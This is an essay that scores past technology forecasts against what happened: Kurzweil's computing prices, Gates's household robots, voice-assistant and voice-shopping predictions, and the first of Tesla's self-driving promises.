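The price of brain-scale computing is the only forecast here taken directly from the curve, and it was far too optimistic. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compared it with Apple's iMac Pro, which could do about 11 trillion calculations per second in a version that cost more than $10,000. The iMac was some 1,800 times too slow, and it was also too expensive, since Kurzweil's $4,000 comes to about $6,000 in 2019 money. A machine full of graphics cards would have done better but still fallen far short. Closing a 1,800-fold gap takes almost eleven doublings, or nine years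 even at Kurzweil's ten-month pace.

By 2025 the gap was smaller. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale that year at $1,999 (roughly $1,000 in 1999 money), does about 100 trillion ordinary calculations per second, 1/200 of what Kurzweil forecast. In the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, Nvidia advertises about 3.4 quadrillion per second, a sixth of his forecast. Four of the cards, which would cost about as much as his $4,000 machine, would also fall short.

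Luu thinks Kurzweil could have predicted the slowdown. Around 2000, chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil extrapolated the curve and trusted that a new technology would continue it. He named carbon nanotube lattices as one such technology and expected them to be common by 2019, but computers still run on silicon.

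Software did better than hardware, as one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and extrapolating from the methods of 1999 would hardly have predicted them. Kurzweil had expected cheap brain-scale hardware first and the software about ten years later. Instead, people were talking with AI programs before any $1,000 computer reached his estimate of the brain's computing power. Most of these programs run in data centers, where many users share expensive machines, so a household could use more computing power than it could afford to buy.

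### Other popular futurists

Kurzweil's record looks less unusual beside those of other futurists. Karnofsky, who had predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein graded, rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits. Clarke was right about as often as Asimov, though Karnofsky found Clarke's correct predictions less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35 percent of the time, often with safe predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. He also contradicted himself, predicting both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it.

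Luu objected that Karnofsky's graders had marked as correct some statements that something "may well" happen. Readers questioned other marks too. Heinlein, for example, had forecast that a single electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The graders first marked this correct, citing autopilots and a military command post, but changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected.

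In Luu's own survey, every futurist whose claims were definite enough to score did poorly. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had called Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", scored only 3 percent for the part of his book *Visions* (1997) that Luu read. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to grade. Those who did well were specialists or cautious. Steve Yegge, a programmer writing about software, got about half of nine predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. But Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and Caplan usually bet against someone else's rash forecast, so neither attempted anything like Kurzweil's description of daily life twenty years ahead.

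Patrick Dixon, who advised companies on future trends, had the best score among the professional futurists, at 10 percent. In *Futurewise* (1998), he predicted that homes would have many phone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. Lines did get cheaper, but people bought mobile phones, and many gave up the one line they had.

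## 2007: Bill Gates and a robot in every home

By the mid-2000s people were buying home robots again, mostly vacuum cleaners and toys. In June 2006 Microsoft announced Robotics Studio, a set of tools for programming robots. The columnist Foley (2006), in *Microsoft's Future Is ... Robotics?*, was unimpressed until she talked to Tandy Trower, the manager in charge of it. Six months later Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, explained the idea behind the product in Scientific American. *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007) argued that robotics was developing much as the personal computer had 30 years earlier. Magazine writers had made the same comparison in 1983, but Gates had helped start the personal computer industry and could explain in more detail what he thought had made it grow.

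### The argument from the PC

Gates began by describing an unnamed young industry in which a few large companies sold specialized machines to businesses, start-ups sold toys and gadgets for hobbyists, and there were few common standards. The description fitted computing in the mid-1970s, and he thought it also fitted robotics in 2007. He compared the robots on car assembly lines to mainframes, the large computers that ran companies' back offices, and robot toys and Lego's programmable kits to the machines that enthusiasts had puzzled over in computer clubs.

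He then gives Microsoft BASIC, the programming language that his company wrote for the first microcomputers, much of the credit for turning the hobby into an industry. BASIC let a program written for one machine run on another, and it was simple enough for beginners. Robot makers had nothing like it, and they usually started from scratch because they could reuse little code from one robot in the next. Trower had toured universities and robotics firms for Gates and found that almost everyone wanted better tools. He quoted Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon University's driverless-car team, as saying that the hardware was mostly there and the remaining problem was software. Gates hoped that Robotics Studio would do for robots what BASIC had done for computers.

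Much of the article is about how Microsoft's tools worked. A robot's program traditionally ran as a single loop that read all the sensors, worked out what to do, sent commands to the motors and started again. If a sensor detected the edge of a staircase while the program was still processing older readings, the robot could fall before the program reached the new one. The tools made it easier to process each sensor's data separately, so that a warning could stop the wheels at once. They also let programmers divide the software into independent parts, so that one part could fail and restart without shutting down the whole robot, and some parts could run on a different computer.

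Gates based his most distinctive forecast on this last feature. A cheap robot could rely on the household's existing PC for heavy computing, such as recognizing objects and navigating. It would be a wireless accessory to the PC, much like a printer. An illustration shows a PC connected to machines that clean the floor, mow the lawn, fold laundry, dispense food and medicine, and guard the house.

Gates also thought that falling prices had removed an old obstacle. One megahertz of processing power had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 but cost pennies by the time he wrote. Laser range finders, which measure the distance to an object, had fallen from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years. He did not project either price to a future date, so his argument was an analogy supported by price trends rather than a trend forecast.

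Gates was more cautious in the article than its title suggests. He wrote that nobody could say with any certainty "when—or even if" the industry would take off, and that it was impossible to predict which uses would drive it. He acknowledged that robots still had great trouble orienting themselves in a room, understanding speech and grasping objects of different shapes, and could even confuse an open door with a window. But he said he could envision robotic devices becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives".

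In an interview a year later for Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), Gates said of the article that he "wouldn't change a thing" and that he somewhat staked his reputation on it. In the same answer he said that it was "very hard" for a robot to move patients and that cleaning up an apartment was "really a tough problem". He also said that robots had no equivalent of word processing, an application that would make everyone want a robot, except perhaps "a tiny bit" in the Roomba. Bushnell had said much the same in 1985, when he asked for a VisiCalc for robots.

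### How many robots households have bought

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts robots sold to households as consumer service robots. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports that close to 20.1 million were sold in 2024, 97 percent of them for domestic tasks, chiefly cleaning floors and mowing lawns. Only 536 were for care at home. IFR explains that care robots must handle less predictable surroundings and meet higher standards of safety and reliability. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025.

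The federation reports that sales grew by 37 percent to 34.2 million, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024. Comparing 34.2 million with the 20.1 million figure for 2024 would instead give growth of 70 percent. The figures differ because the federation surveys a sample of manufacturers that changes every year and does not scale the results up to the whole industry. The sample had 298 producers in IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024) and 238 in the 2026 report. In both releases, the federation says that comparing data from different reports is "strongly discouraged".

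Comparing sales figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) across different years can produce absurd results. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (IFR, 2019) reports that households bought more than 11.6 million floor-cleaning robots in 2018. Jurkat's article on the IFR site is titled *2.1 million domestic floor cleaning robots sold in 2023*. Jurkat describes a mature market whose growth had slowed, not one whose sales had fallen by four-fifths, as the two figures together would imply. The figures are still useful for rough size and for the shares within a single year.

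Even the largest figure falls far short of a robot in every home. If people had bought 34.2 million robots a year for five years, and every one still worked, fewer than one in ten of the world's more than two billion households would have one. The sample leaves out some manufacturers, but the conclusion would change only if it left out most of the market.

### Scoring the dated forecasts

The three dated forecasts in Gates's article all came from other organizations, so their accuracy reflects on those sources as much as on him. He did consider the forecasts credible enough to print.

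Gates took his shortest-term forecast from the International Federation of Robotics. He wrote that about two million personal robots were in use in 2004 and that another seven million "will be installed by 2008". The figures match those in *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which published the statistics with the federation. The release gave a less definite forecast that sales of domestic robots in 2005 to 2008 "could reach" 4.5 million, and forecast another 2.5 million entertainment robots.

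IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) puts total sales by the end of 2008 at about 4.4 million domestic robots and 2.8 million entertainment robots. Subtracting the 2.1 million sold by the end of 2004 leaves 5.1 million, or 73 percent of the forecast. This calculation compares two reports, which the federation now advises against, and some manufacturers had not supplied figures. Still, a shortfall of about a quarter is a fairly good result for a market that was only a few years old. People bought about 940,000 robot vacuums in 2008, and at that rate sales would have reached the forecast total within about two years.

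The South Korean target was much further off. Gates wrote that the country's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. The New York Times' *In a wired South Korea, robots will feel right at home* reported a later ministry forecast, between 2015 and 2020, and UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) gave 2020. The ministry planned to start with a trial in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. Its wheeled robots, at $1,000 to $2,000 each, would clean, read to children, look after pets and identify visitors.

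Korea did not have a robot in every home by 2013, the deadline in Gates's article, or by 2020. Sales of robot vacuums give an idea of how far it got. LG launched the first Korean model in 2003. It had sold 100,000 in the country by 2011 and 400,000 by April 2016, according to its press release *LG 로보킹, 국내 누적 판매량 업계 첫 40만대* (2016). LG put its share of the Korean market since 2011 at about half, which suggests total sales of roughly 800,000 by 2016, or one robot for every 24 of the country's roughly 19 million households.

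By then the Korean government had changed its goals. *Korea Looks to Become Robot Powerhouse* (Kim, 2009) reported a new plan to build a domestic robot market worth four trillion won and rank among the world's top three countries in robotics by 2013. A country can meet goals like these by selling robots to factories.

The longest-range forecast came from the Japanese Robot Association, which expected the personal-robot industry to grow from about $5 billion a year to more than $50 billion a year by 2025. That forecast was almost certainly wrong. The 34.2 million consumer robots in the IFR's 2025 count would have had to cost an average of $1,460 each to be worth that much. In 2018 the average was about $225, since the IFR valued 16.3 million robots at $3.66 billion. Even if the 2025 sample missed half of all sales, the average price would have had to be about $730.

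The starting figure looks wrong too. If personal robots were already worth $5 billion a year in 2007, the value of annual sales must have fallen by 2018, even though several times as many robots were sold. The association may have counted other goods and services, or the $5 billion may have included factory robots. The verdict here applies to the claim as Gates printed it.

Gates's own forecasts are harder to score because they have no deadline. He thought it "quite likely" that robots would play an important role in giving elderly people physical assistance and even companionship. Trower evidently agreed, since he left Microsoft and started Hoaloha Robotics to develop a robot that would help elderly and disabled people live independently (Tobe, 2010, *Founder of Microsoft Robotics Studio Retires and Launches New Start-up*). Fourteen years later, the whole industry's recorded sales of robots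 for care at home came to 536. The forecast had not come true by then, but if robots are allowed the 30 years that PCs took, it can't be called false until 2037.

Gates returned to the subject in January 2015, when he answered questions on Reddit. He expected faster progress in the next 30 years than ever before. Within "the next 10", he wrote, computers would become very good at vision, speech and translation. In the next sentence, he wrote that "picking fruit or moving a hospital patient will be solved". Design News (2015) added the missing word "years" after "10". Softpedia (2015) emphasized the 30 years and told readers to expect robots to be common by about 2045. The ten-year reading seems more natural for the tasks he named, which would make them due in January 2025.

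Computers were very good at recognizing speech and translating by then. A few companies had robots picking apples, strawberries or tomatoes on working farms, but people still picked most of the fruit that needs careful handling. The IFR counted close to 19,500 farm robots sold in 2024, a category that also includes machines for milking and cultivation. Laboratory robots had lifted people out of bed even before Gates wrote, but hospital staff still moved patients by hand or with hoists they operated. Gates had called this task very hard in 2008, and that earlier judgment seems to have been right.

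| Claim | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, cited by Gates: seven million more personal robots | Adoption | End of 2008 | Late | Too early |
| Korean ministry, cited by Gates: a robot in every home | Adoption | End of 2013 | False | Too early |
| Japanese Robot Association, cited by Gates: personal robots worth over $50 billion a year | Adoption | End of 2025 | False | Too early |
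| Gates: robots will be important in helping the elderly | Adoption | None given | Too vague to score | None recorded |
| Gates, 2015: computers will be very good at vision, speech and translation | Capability | January 2025 | True | None |
| Gates, 2015: robots will be able to pick fruit | Capability | January 2025 | Partly true | Too early |
| Gates, 2015: robots will be able to move hospital patients | Capability | January 2025 | False | Too early |

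### Where robots followed the PC and where they did not

Gates was right about sensors. LG's first robot vacuum, in 2003, detected obstacles with ultrasound. The company added two cameras in 2009 and a third in 2011, and a model from 2015 had 51 sensors and built a map of the home. The early Roomba covered the floor by what Jurkat calls a random walk. Cheap sensors and processors let companies sell a machine that kept track of where it had been, at a price many households would pay.

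He was also right that most household robots would do one job and would look nothing like C-3PO, the humanoid robot in Star Wars. Nearly all the consumer robots sold since then fit that description. This was an easy forecast, since the Roomba had been on sale for more than four years and his article had a picture of one. It was less obvious that a robot for a single chore would find a mass market. The federation's first forecast of robot vacuum sales, made in 2002, ranged from 25,000 to several million over the next four years.

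The comparison with BASIC held up less well. Later events came close to testing it, because robot builders did get a common software layer, though most used one that didn't come from Microsoft. A California company, Willow Garage, released the free Robot Operating System (ROS), which researchers widely adopted. Shakespeare, an engineer at the consultancy TTP, notes in *Robots as domestic servants?*, a look back at Gates's article, that Willow Garage also built a research robot, the PR2, which could fold towels. Even with standard software, the company still had no product for the home. In 2010 the PR2 cost $400,000, made many mistakes and took nearly 25 minutes per towel.

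Like VisiCalc, BASIC let more people use something that computers already did well. Robots in 2007 could not reliably handle the contents of an ordinary room, so a shared language mostly helped researchers work on the problem. Shakespeare blames the cost and immaturity of mechanical parts and computing. He adds that IBM and the makers of compatible computers were competing to build the hardware when Microsoft sold its MS-DOS operating system, while robot makers had no such competition. A defender of Gates could reply that common tools speed up research, and that a later research robot, Blue, reportedly cost $3,000 and folded a towel in about a minute. Shakespeare attributes that improvement to machine learning and cheaper hardware.

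Microsoft released the fourth version of its robotics software in March 2012 and closed its robotics research team two years later. In *The Humans Are Dead*, the engineer Feniello (2014) announced the closure on his last day. Microsoft was cutting about 18,000 jobs at the time, most of them because it had bought Nokia's phone business, according to Neowin's *Microsoft layoffs claims Robotics Research team over the weekend* (2014). The timing is therefore weak evidence of how the company judged the robots themselves.

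The home PC did not become the robots' hub either. In the Korean trial of 2006, most of the processing already took place over the internet, and owners controlled half the robots by cell phone. By 2014 an LG vacuum stored its route using its own cameras and sent its cleaning record to an app, according to LG Electronics' *LG전자, 1달간 매일 로봇청소기 한 대씩 쏜다* (2014). Gates was right that a cheap robot could use a computer somewhere else, but he expected that computer to be the PC, which ran his own company's software. He also told his interviewer in 2008 that Japan and Korea had the most energy in robot hardware. By 2025 the five largest makers of robot vacuums were all Chinese, according to the business news site Bizhankook.

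### Gates on pocket computers and online services

Gates's earlier forecasts about how people would use computers turned out better. In *The Road Ahead* (1995), written with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson, he described a "wallet PC" that would fit in a pocket, handle messages and schedules, show photographs, give directions and replace cash. In *Business @ the Speed of Thought* (1999), he expected people to compare prices, pay bills and consult doctors online, and to carry small devices that kept them constantly in touch. Smartphones and websites now do all of this for billions of people, although Microsoft did not make the phones that succeeded.

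In all of these books and articles, Gates reasoned from the PC and had software to sell. The forecasts differed in what the machines had to do. A wallet PC stores, sends and displays information, which computers did well in 1995, so it mainly needed smaller parts, better batteries and a wireless network, all of which engineers could steadily improve. A robot that folds laundry or lifts a patient also has to handle objects that differ every time, and cheaper chips did not provide that skill.

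The contrast is probably weaker than it looks. Handheld organizers and online shops already existed in 1999, so some of those forecasts were fairly safe, and people tend to remember the ones that came true. Most of the forecasts also had no deadline. When Gates did give dates for computing, he was sometimes badly wrong. In 2001 he predicted that tablets would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America within five years, and in 2004 that spam email would be solved within two.

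## Voice assistants: predictions for 2020 and 2025

In 2007 Gates wrote that understanding speech was one of the things robots still did badly. In 2011 Apple put Siri, an assistant that responds to spoken requests, on the iPhone. Amazon released the Echo, a loudspeaker that people control by talking to an assistant called Alexa, in 2014, and Google launched a similar speaker in 2016. The speakers sold well, and many columnists and analysts concluded that people would soon talk to computers instead of typing.

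Wadhwa and Salkever (2017), in *Alexa! Give Us Back Our Freedom!*, wrote that the world was "surely moving from text to voice as the primary interface on the Internet". Their evidence was that the Echo had been the hit of the 2016 holiday season and that Amazon had sold 15 million by September 2017. They disliked the change, which they thought would leave people with fewer choices. Unlike several earlier forecasts, theirs had no date, so it is too vague to score.

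### How a forecast from Baidu became "50% voice search"

In September 2014, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted of these forecasts. He told a meetup in San Francisco that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images" (VentureBeat, 2014). The Echo was not yet on sale, so he was thinking of smartphones. One in ten of Baidu's queries already came by speech. Ng thought that speaking was more natural than typing, and that a shopper could identify a handbag faster by photographing it than by describing it.

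He was thinking of internet users in China. According to Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search*, the country had 632 million of them that June, and 83 percent went online by phone. Most had never learned to search by typing. In an interview in the magazine Fast Company, the forecast also came with a condition, "if progress continues at its current rate". Leaving images aside, the spoken share of all queries would have had to grow from 10 to 50 percent, or by about 38 percent a year for five years.

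The forecast lost its details as people passed it on. In June 2016 the venture capitalist Mary Meeker quoted Ng in her annual slides on internet trends, which the technology industry reads closely. infoDOCKET (2016) repeated the claim as a forecast for the next five years, which moved the deadline from 2019 to 2021. Quartz's *Mary Meeker’s 2016 internet trends report* gave the date as 2020 and applied the claim to all online searches. Both reports still mentioned images.

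By November, the forecast no longer mentioned images either. The marketing agency Edit reproduced a tweet from a conference that read "50% of all searches will be voice searches by 2020" and credited comScore, a company that measures online audiences. Edit worked out that half of Google's expected searches in 2020 would be about 1.2 trillion, and advised caution about the number. Bizibl, in *Just say it*, a guide for marketers, and the polling company YouGov were less careful and repeated the credit to comScore. So did Stewart (2019) in *Speaking up*, which also turned a separate forecast about web browsing into one about searches.

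In January 2020 Clark, who writes about search marketing, emailed comScore to ask for the source. The company answered that it had never published the prediction and that Ng had made it. The search-analytics company SISTRIX also traced the claim to Ng, and found nothing like it in comScore's study of voice technology.

The forecast was wrong even in its original form. Nobody seems to have published a full count of spoken, typed and image searches, so the evidence is indirect. SISTRIX surveyed people in Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States in December 2017 and again in November 2019, and found no significant growth in the use of voice. Google had announced in 2016 that 20 percent of US queries in its app and on Android phones were spoken, but it counted commands such as "set the alarm" as queries. It released no newer figure in the following three and a half years. CNNMoney's *Hey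 Siri* (2017) cited the same 20 percent as a sign that voice was becoming more popular than typing, although 80 percent of those queries were still typed.

### Gartner's forecasts for 2019 and 2020

The research firm Gartner (2016) predicted in October 2016 that by 2020 "30 percent of web browsing sessions will be done without a screen". Gartner was extrapolating from the Echo and Google Home, which it argued freed people's hands and eyes so they could use the web while driving, cooking or exercising. According to Meeker's slides that year, only about 5 percent of Amazon's US customers owned an Echo.

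When Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer presented the forecasts, he added that by 2020 an average person would be having "more conversations with bots than with their spouse", according to TechCentral.ie's *By 2020, you’ll talk more to machines than a spouse*. IT World Canada linked this prediction directly to Alexa and Siri.

In a further press release in December, Gartner (2016) predicted that by 2019 people would carry out 20 percent of their smartphone interactions through virtual personal assistants. Gartner based this partly on a survey of 3,021 people in the United States, Britain and China. Of those surveyed, 42 percent of the Americans and 32 percent of the Britons had used an assistant on their phones in the previous three months.

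Some of the survey's other figures look inconsistent. Gartner reported that 54 percent of American and British respondents had used Siri in those three months, more than had used any assistant at all. It also reported that over 37 percent used an assistant every day, but the two countries' figures for any use in three months average only 37 percent. These were most likely percentages of assistant users, not of everyone surveyed. If so, only about one person in seven used an assistant daily. Darrow (2016), in *Why Smartphone Virtual Assistants Will Be Taking Over for Your Apps Soon*, reported the daily figure as more than a third of consumers.

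SISTRIX found that 65 percent of Americans used at least one voice assistant in 2019. For assistants to account for 20 percent of everyone's interactions, as forecast, those people would have had to use one for nearly a third of their own, counting every message, photo and web page. Researchers at the Reuters Institute found no such heavy use of smart speakers. In Digital News Report's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*, they reported that owners were mostly satisfied but used the speakers largely for music, weather and timers. Owners gave up on complicated tasks because they could not remember the right commands or the speakers misheard them.

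The same evidence counts against the forecast about browsing. Even if every question to a speaker counts as a browsing session, people browsed far more on phones and computers. The forecast about spouses is looser, since "conversation" could mean anything from a request for a timer to a long talk, and anyone without a spouse could satisfy it with one chat. But for it to hold for the average person in 2020, most people would have had to talk to bots several times a day, and in most of the world few did.

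### The $40 billion voice-shopping market

In February 2018 OC&C Strategy Consultants forecast that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through voice shopping by 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2017. *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018), from the industry news site Voicebot, reported that the firm also expected the share of American homes with a smart speaker to rise from 13 to 55 percent over the same period. OC&C argued that smart speakers would create voice shopping just as smartphones had created mobile shopping. Its *Voice shopping in the UK to be worth £3.5bn by 2022* (2018) made the same argument for Britain, forecasting growth from £0.2 billion to £3.5 billion.

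Sales of speakers could account for only part of the American increase. If the number of homes with speakers had quadrupled and each had spent as much as before, voice shopping would have reached about $8 billion. To reach $40 billion, each home with a speaker also had to spend about five times as much, roughly $550 a year on average, and the speakers' popularity was no evidence that this would happen.

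OC&C had surveyed 1,500 smart-speaker owners, but answers to such surveys turned out to be unreliable. Its American report found that 36 percent of owners shopped by voice, while two other surveys found 22 or 23 percent. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* cites a September 2017 survey in which 57 percent of owners said they had ordered something through a speaker.

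In August 2018, the news site The Information reported internal Amazon figures. According to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*, people had used only 2 percent of the 50 million Alexa speakers to buy anything from Amazon that year, and 90 percent of those who tried it did not try again. Amazon disputed the numbers but supplied no others. The surveys asked different questions, and some counted purchases made at any time, but this could hardly explain a gap between 57 and 2 percent. At the $300 a year per buyer that OC&C estimated, one million buyers would have spent $300 million, a sixth of OC&C's figure for 2017.

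Shopping by voice is awkward because a speaker has to read the options aloud. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, thought voice was good for reordering things like detergent, but told an interviewer that "most online shopping is going to be facilitated by having a display", according to VentureBeat. About 20 percent of Alexa owners asked it about deals or deliveries, Retail Dive reported, but they probably placed their orders on other devices.

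No official count of voice shopping exists for 2022, but $40 billion is very hard to believe. Statista's *Number of smart speaker mobile commerce users in the United States* forecast 33 million users for that year, including people who had only looked up a product or put one in a shopping cart. To reach $40 billion, they would have had to spend an average of about $1,200 each.

| Claim | Part | Deadline | Verdict | Direction of error |
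|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng: half of searches will use speech or images | Adoption | September 2019 | False | Too early |
| Gartner: assistants will handle 20% of smartphone interactions | Adoption | End of 2019 | False | Too early |
| Gartner: 30% of browsing sessions will need no screen | Adoption | End of 2020 | False | Too early |
| Gartner: the average person will converse more with bots than with a spouse | Adoption | End of 2020 | False | Too early |
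| OC&C: Americans will spend $40 billion a year by voice | Adoption | End of 2022 | False | Too early |

### What Amazon lost on its devices

Amazon and its partners had sold around 500 million devices with Alexa by 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Amazon had expected owners to order from its store through Alexa, but most asked for things that earned the company no money.

The Wall Street Journal obtained internal documents showing that Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. GeekWire notes that Amazon kept investing because, by its own measures, the devices raised sales elsewhere in the company. The division also sold Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so not all of the losses came from Alexa. Still, a former senior employee told the Journal, as quoted by Futurism, "We worried we’ve hired 10,000 people and we’ve built a smart timer."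 In November 2022, Amazon planned to lay off about 10,000 people, with the largest share in the devices division, according to Fortune (2022).

### A bet on speaking minutes

In 2019, AI Magazine published a bet between two AI researchers, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, on whether voice would be a mainstream way of using intelligent assistants by 2025. The bet opened a column called *The AI Bookie*, which asked researchers for predictions that people could judge "clearly and unambiguously" when they came due. To settle it, Aroyo and Welty chose to measure the minutes people spent speaking to each device.

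By 2019 there were good arguments for and against voice. Speech recognition had improved quickly, speakers were cheap, and talking left people's hands free. But many owners used only a few simple commands, and Bezos had conceded that shoppers needed a screen. Ng himself had told a Sydney audience that a system that got one word in 20 wrong was too annoying to use often, according to CIO Australia's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*. If errors are independent, such a system gets every word of a ten-word request right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for a system that is 99 percent accurate.

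Minutes spent speaking to a voice assistant are a better measure of use than sales, because they exclude unused speakers. They also exclude time spent listening to music. Amazon's Japanese business said in October 2026 that customers there had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, and had played more than 520 million hours of music through Echo devices in the past year, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). If each interaction took three seconds of speech, people spoke to Alexa for about 8 million hours a year, and listened to more than 60 hours of music for every hour they spent talking to it.

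The measure also has weaknesses. If someone buys a second speaker and talks as much as before, their minutes per device fall by half. And speaking time can rise while voice makes up a smaller share of assistant use, if typing grows faster.

The deadline has passed, but the column's AAAI archive lists no result, and the companies that could count speaking minutes do not seem to publish the figures. In *AI Bookie*, Bollacker and Paritosh (2021) reviewed the column and wrote that researchers liked the idea of scientific betting but hardly ever offered a bet. No one had challenged any of ten predictions by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, including one about driverless cars.

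Without the minutes, the answer depends on what "mainstream" means. If it means much of the public uses voice at least sometimes, voice was mainstream in the United States before the bet began. If it means voice is the main way people use assistants, voice almost certainly was not mainstream in 2025, because by then the most popular assistants were chatbots and most people typed to them.

### Why people began by typing

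Voice assistants of the 2010s first used speech-recognition software to turn sound into text. Another program then matched the text to one of the requests that engineers had prepared for, such as setting an alarm, and the assistant carried out the request and gave a scripted reply. Better speech recognition reduced transcription errors, but the assistants still could not handle requests that engineers had not prepared for.

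Meeker's slides tracked accuracy at the first stage, which rose from about 70 percent to 90 percent in five years and then to 95 percent. This real progress probably made talking to computers look closer than it was. Some sceptics made the opposite mistake and took Siri's failings as evidence about AI in general.

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, solved the later stages. They compose answers as they go, so they can respond to requests that no engineer foresaw and follow a conversation from one turn to the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a text interface in November 2022, and Amazon's Alexa staff began testing it within hours. They found that it sometimes wrote better code for controlling some Alexa features than Amazon's own systems did, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Fortune.

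Some of the forecasters were partly right about where computing was heading. Gartner expected assistants to become an accepted part of daily life and to take on more complex tasks, and it noted in its December 2016 release that people could also type to them. Hundreds of millions of people now ask software for help in ordinary sentences. But Gartner expected this to grow out of Siri, Alexa and the messaging bots of the time, and it came instead from a product that worked without a speaker or microphone. Amazon had sold hundreds of millions of devices by then, but it still had to rebuild its assistant around the technology behind that product.

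Voice assistants have also gained from the change. The rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, is free to Amazon Prime members on Echo devices and tablets, in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Fire TV users have nearly twice as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). This suggests that the old assistant's limits had held back demand, although television may be an unusually easy case for voice because typing with a remote control is tedious.

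Voice shopping is harder to judge. Amazon says more than 400 million people used Alexa for Shopping, its AI shopping assistant, within a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). But the figure does not show how many of them used voice or how much they bought.

Figures for how much people speak to chatbots are scarce too. In Manifold's prediction market *Will more people interact with AI via voice than via text*, traders gave voice a 20 percent chance of being ahead at the end of 2027. One trader remarked that far more people typed to ChatGPT than used its voice mode, even though it worked well. Typing is private and easy to correct, and people can skim a long written answer faster than they can listen to it.

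OpenAI has since released a new speech interface, ChatGPT Live. According to *Talk To Me*, by restructurednews, it comes close to natural conversation apart from a slight delay before each reply. Investors are again forecasting the end of typing. In December 2025, Marc Andrusko of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted that by 2026 the input box would disappear as the main interface for AI applications. Crook (2026), writing in August for another investment firm that is optimistic about voice, conceded in *Voice is the Gateway Drug to Next-Gen AI* that the box was still there.

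## Driverless cars: predictions for 2017 to 2025

Many of the best-known forecasts of driverless cars date from the same years as the voice forecasts, and they also started from products already on sale. By 2016 several carmakers sold driver assistance, which keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead while the driver watches the road. Tesla, which called its version Autopilot, also sent new software to its cars over the internet, as phone makers do, so a car could gain abilities after purchase. If a car already steered itself on the highway, driving itself everywhere could seem only a few updates away.

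### The car as a computer awaiting its software

In March 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described autonomous vehicles as a "solved problem". Fortune (2015) reported the remark but said that sitting back during the daily commute was "still years away". The magazine was right, but its forecast was vague enough to fit almost any date.

In October 2016 Musk told reporters that every new Tesla would have the hardware for full self-driving. Each car would have eight cameras instead of one and 40 times the computing power, making it "basically a supercomputer in a car", as Inverse quoted him. The software would come later. According to CarAdvice's *All new Tesla cars will make full self-driving leap in 2017*, the new cars would at first do less than the old ones, but they would catch up within two months and then improve significantly every month.

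Musk reasoned that people drive by sight, so "once you solve cameras or vision, then autonomy is solved", he said in a TED talk transcribed by Bronner (2017) in *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*. He was not simply extrapolating from Autopilot, which he said was no more self-driving than an aircraft's autopilot is self-flying. Like McComb and Gates on household robots, he thought the hardware was mostly ready and the remaining work was in software.

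The comparison with phones leaves out the fact that the main benefit of a driverless car comes only when the driver can stop paying attention. A phone owner benefits from each small improvement as it arrives, but even a large improvement to a car doesn't bring that main benefit if someone still has to watch the road.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

Musk promised a demonstration by the end of 2017 in which a Tesla would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York and then park itself, "without the need for a single touch, including the charging". Fortune (2017) called this "a tall order". In his TED talk that April, Musk said Tesla was still on track for November or December. He was fairly confident that the car could change destination on the day and head for Toronto.

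The interviewer also asked when someone could buy a Tesla, fall asleep in it and wake up safely at the destination. Musk thought that was about two years away. He said owners would be able to send their cars out to carry paying passengers, which he called "100 percent what will occur", but he gave no date.

BusinessLIVE's *All new Tesla models will be able to be self-driving* (2016) reported that rival carmakers expected to offer autonomous driving by 2019 or 2021. These forecasts are too vague to score, because "autonomous driving" could mean anything from better highway assistance to a driverless taxi. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) checked a list of 21 industry forecasts as it stood in March 2017. Twelve had passed their dates, and none of the 21 had come true.

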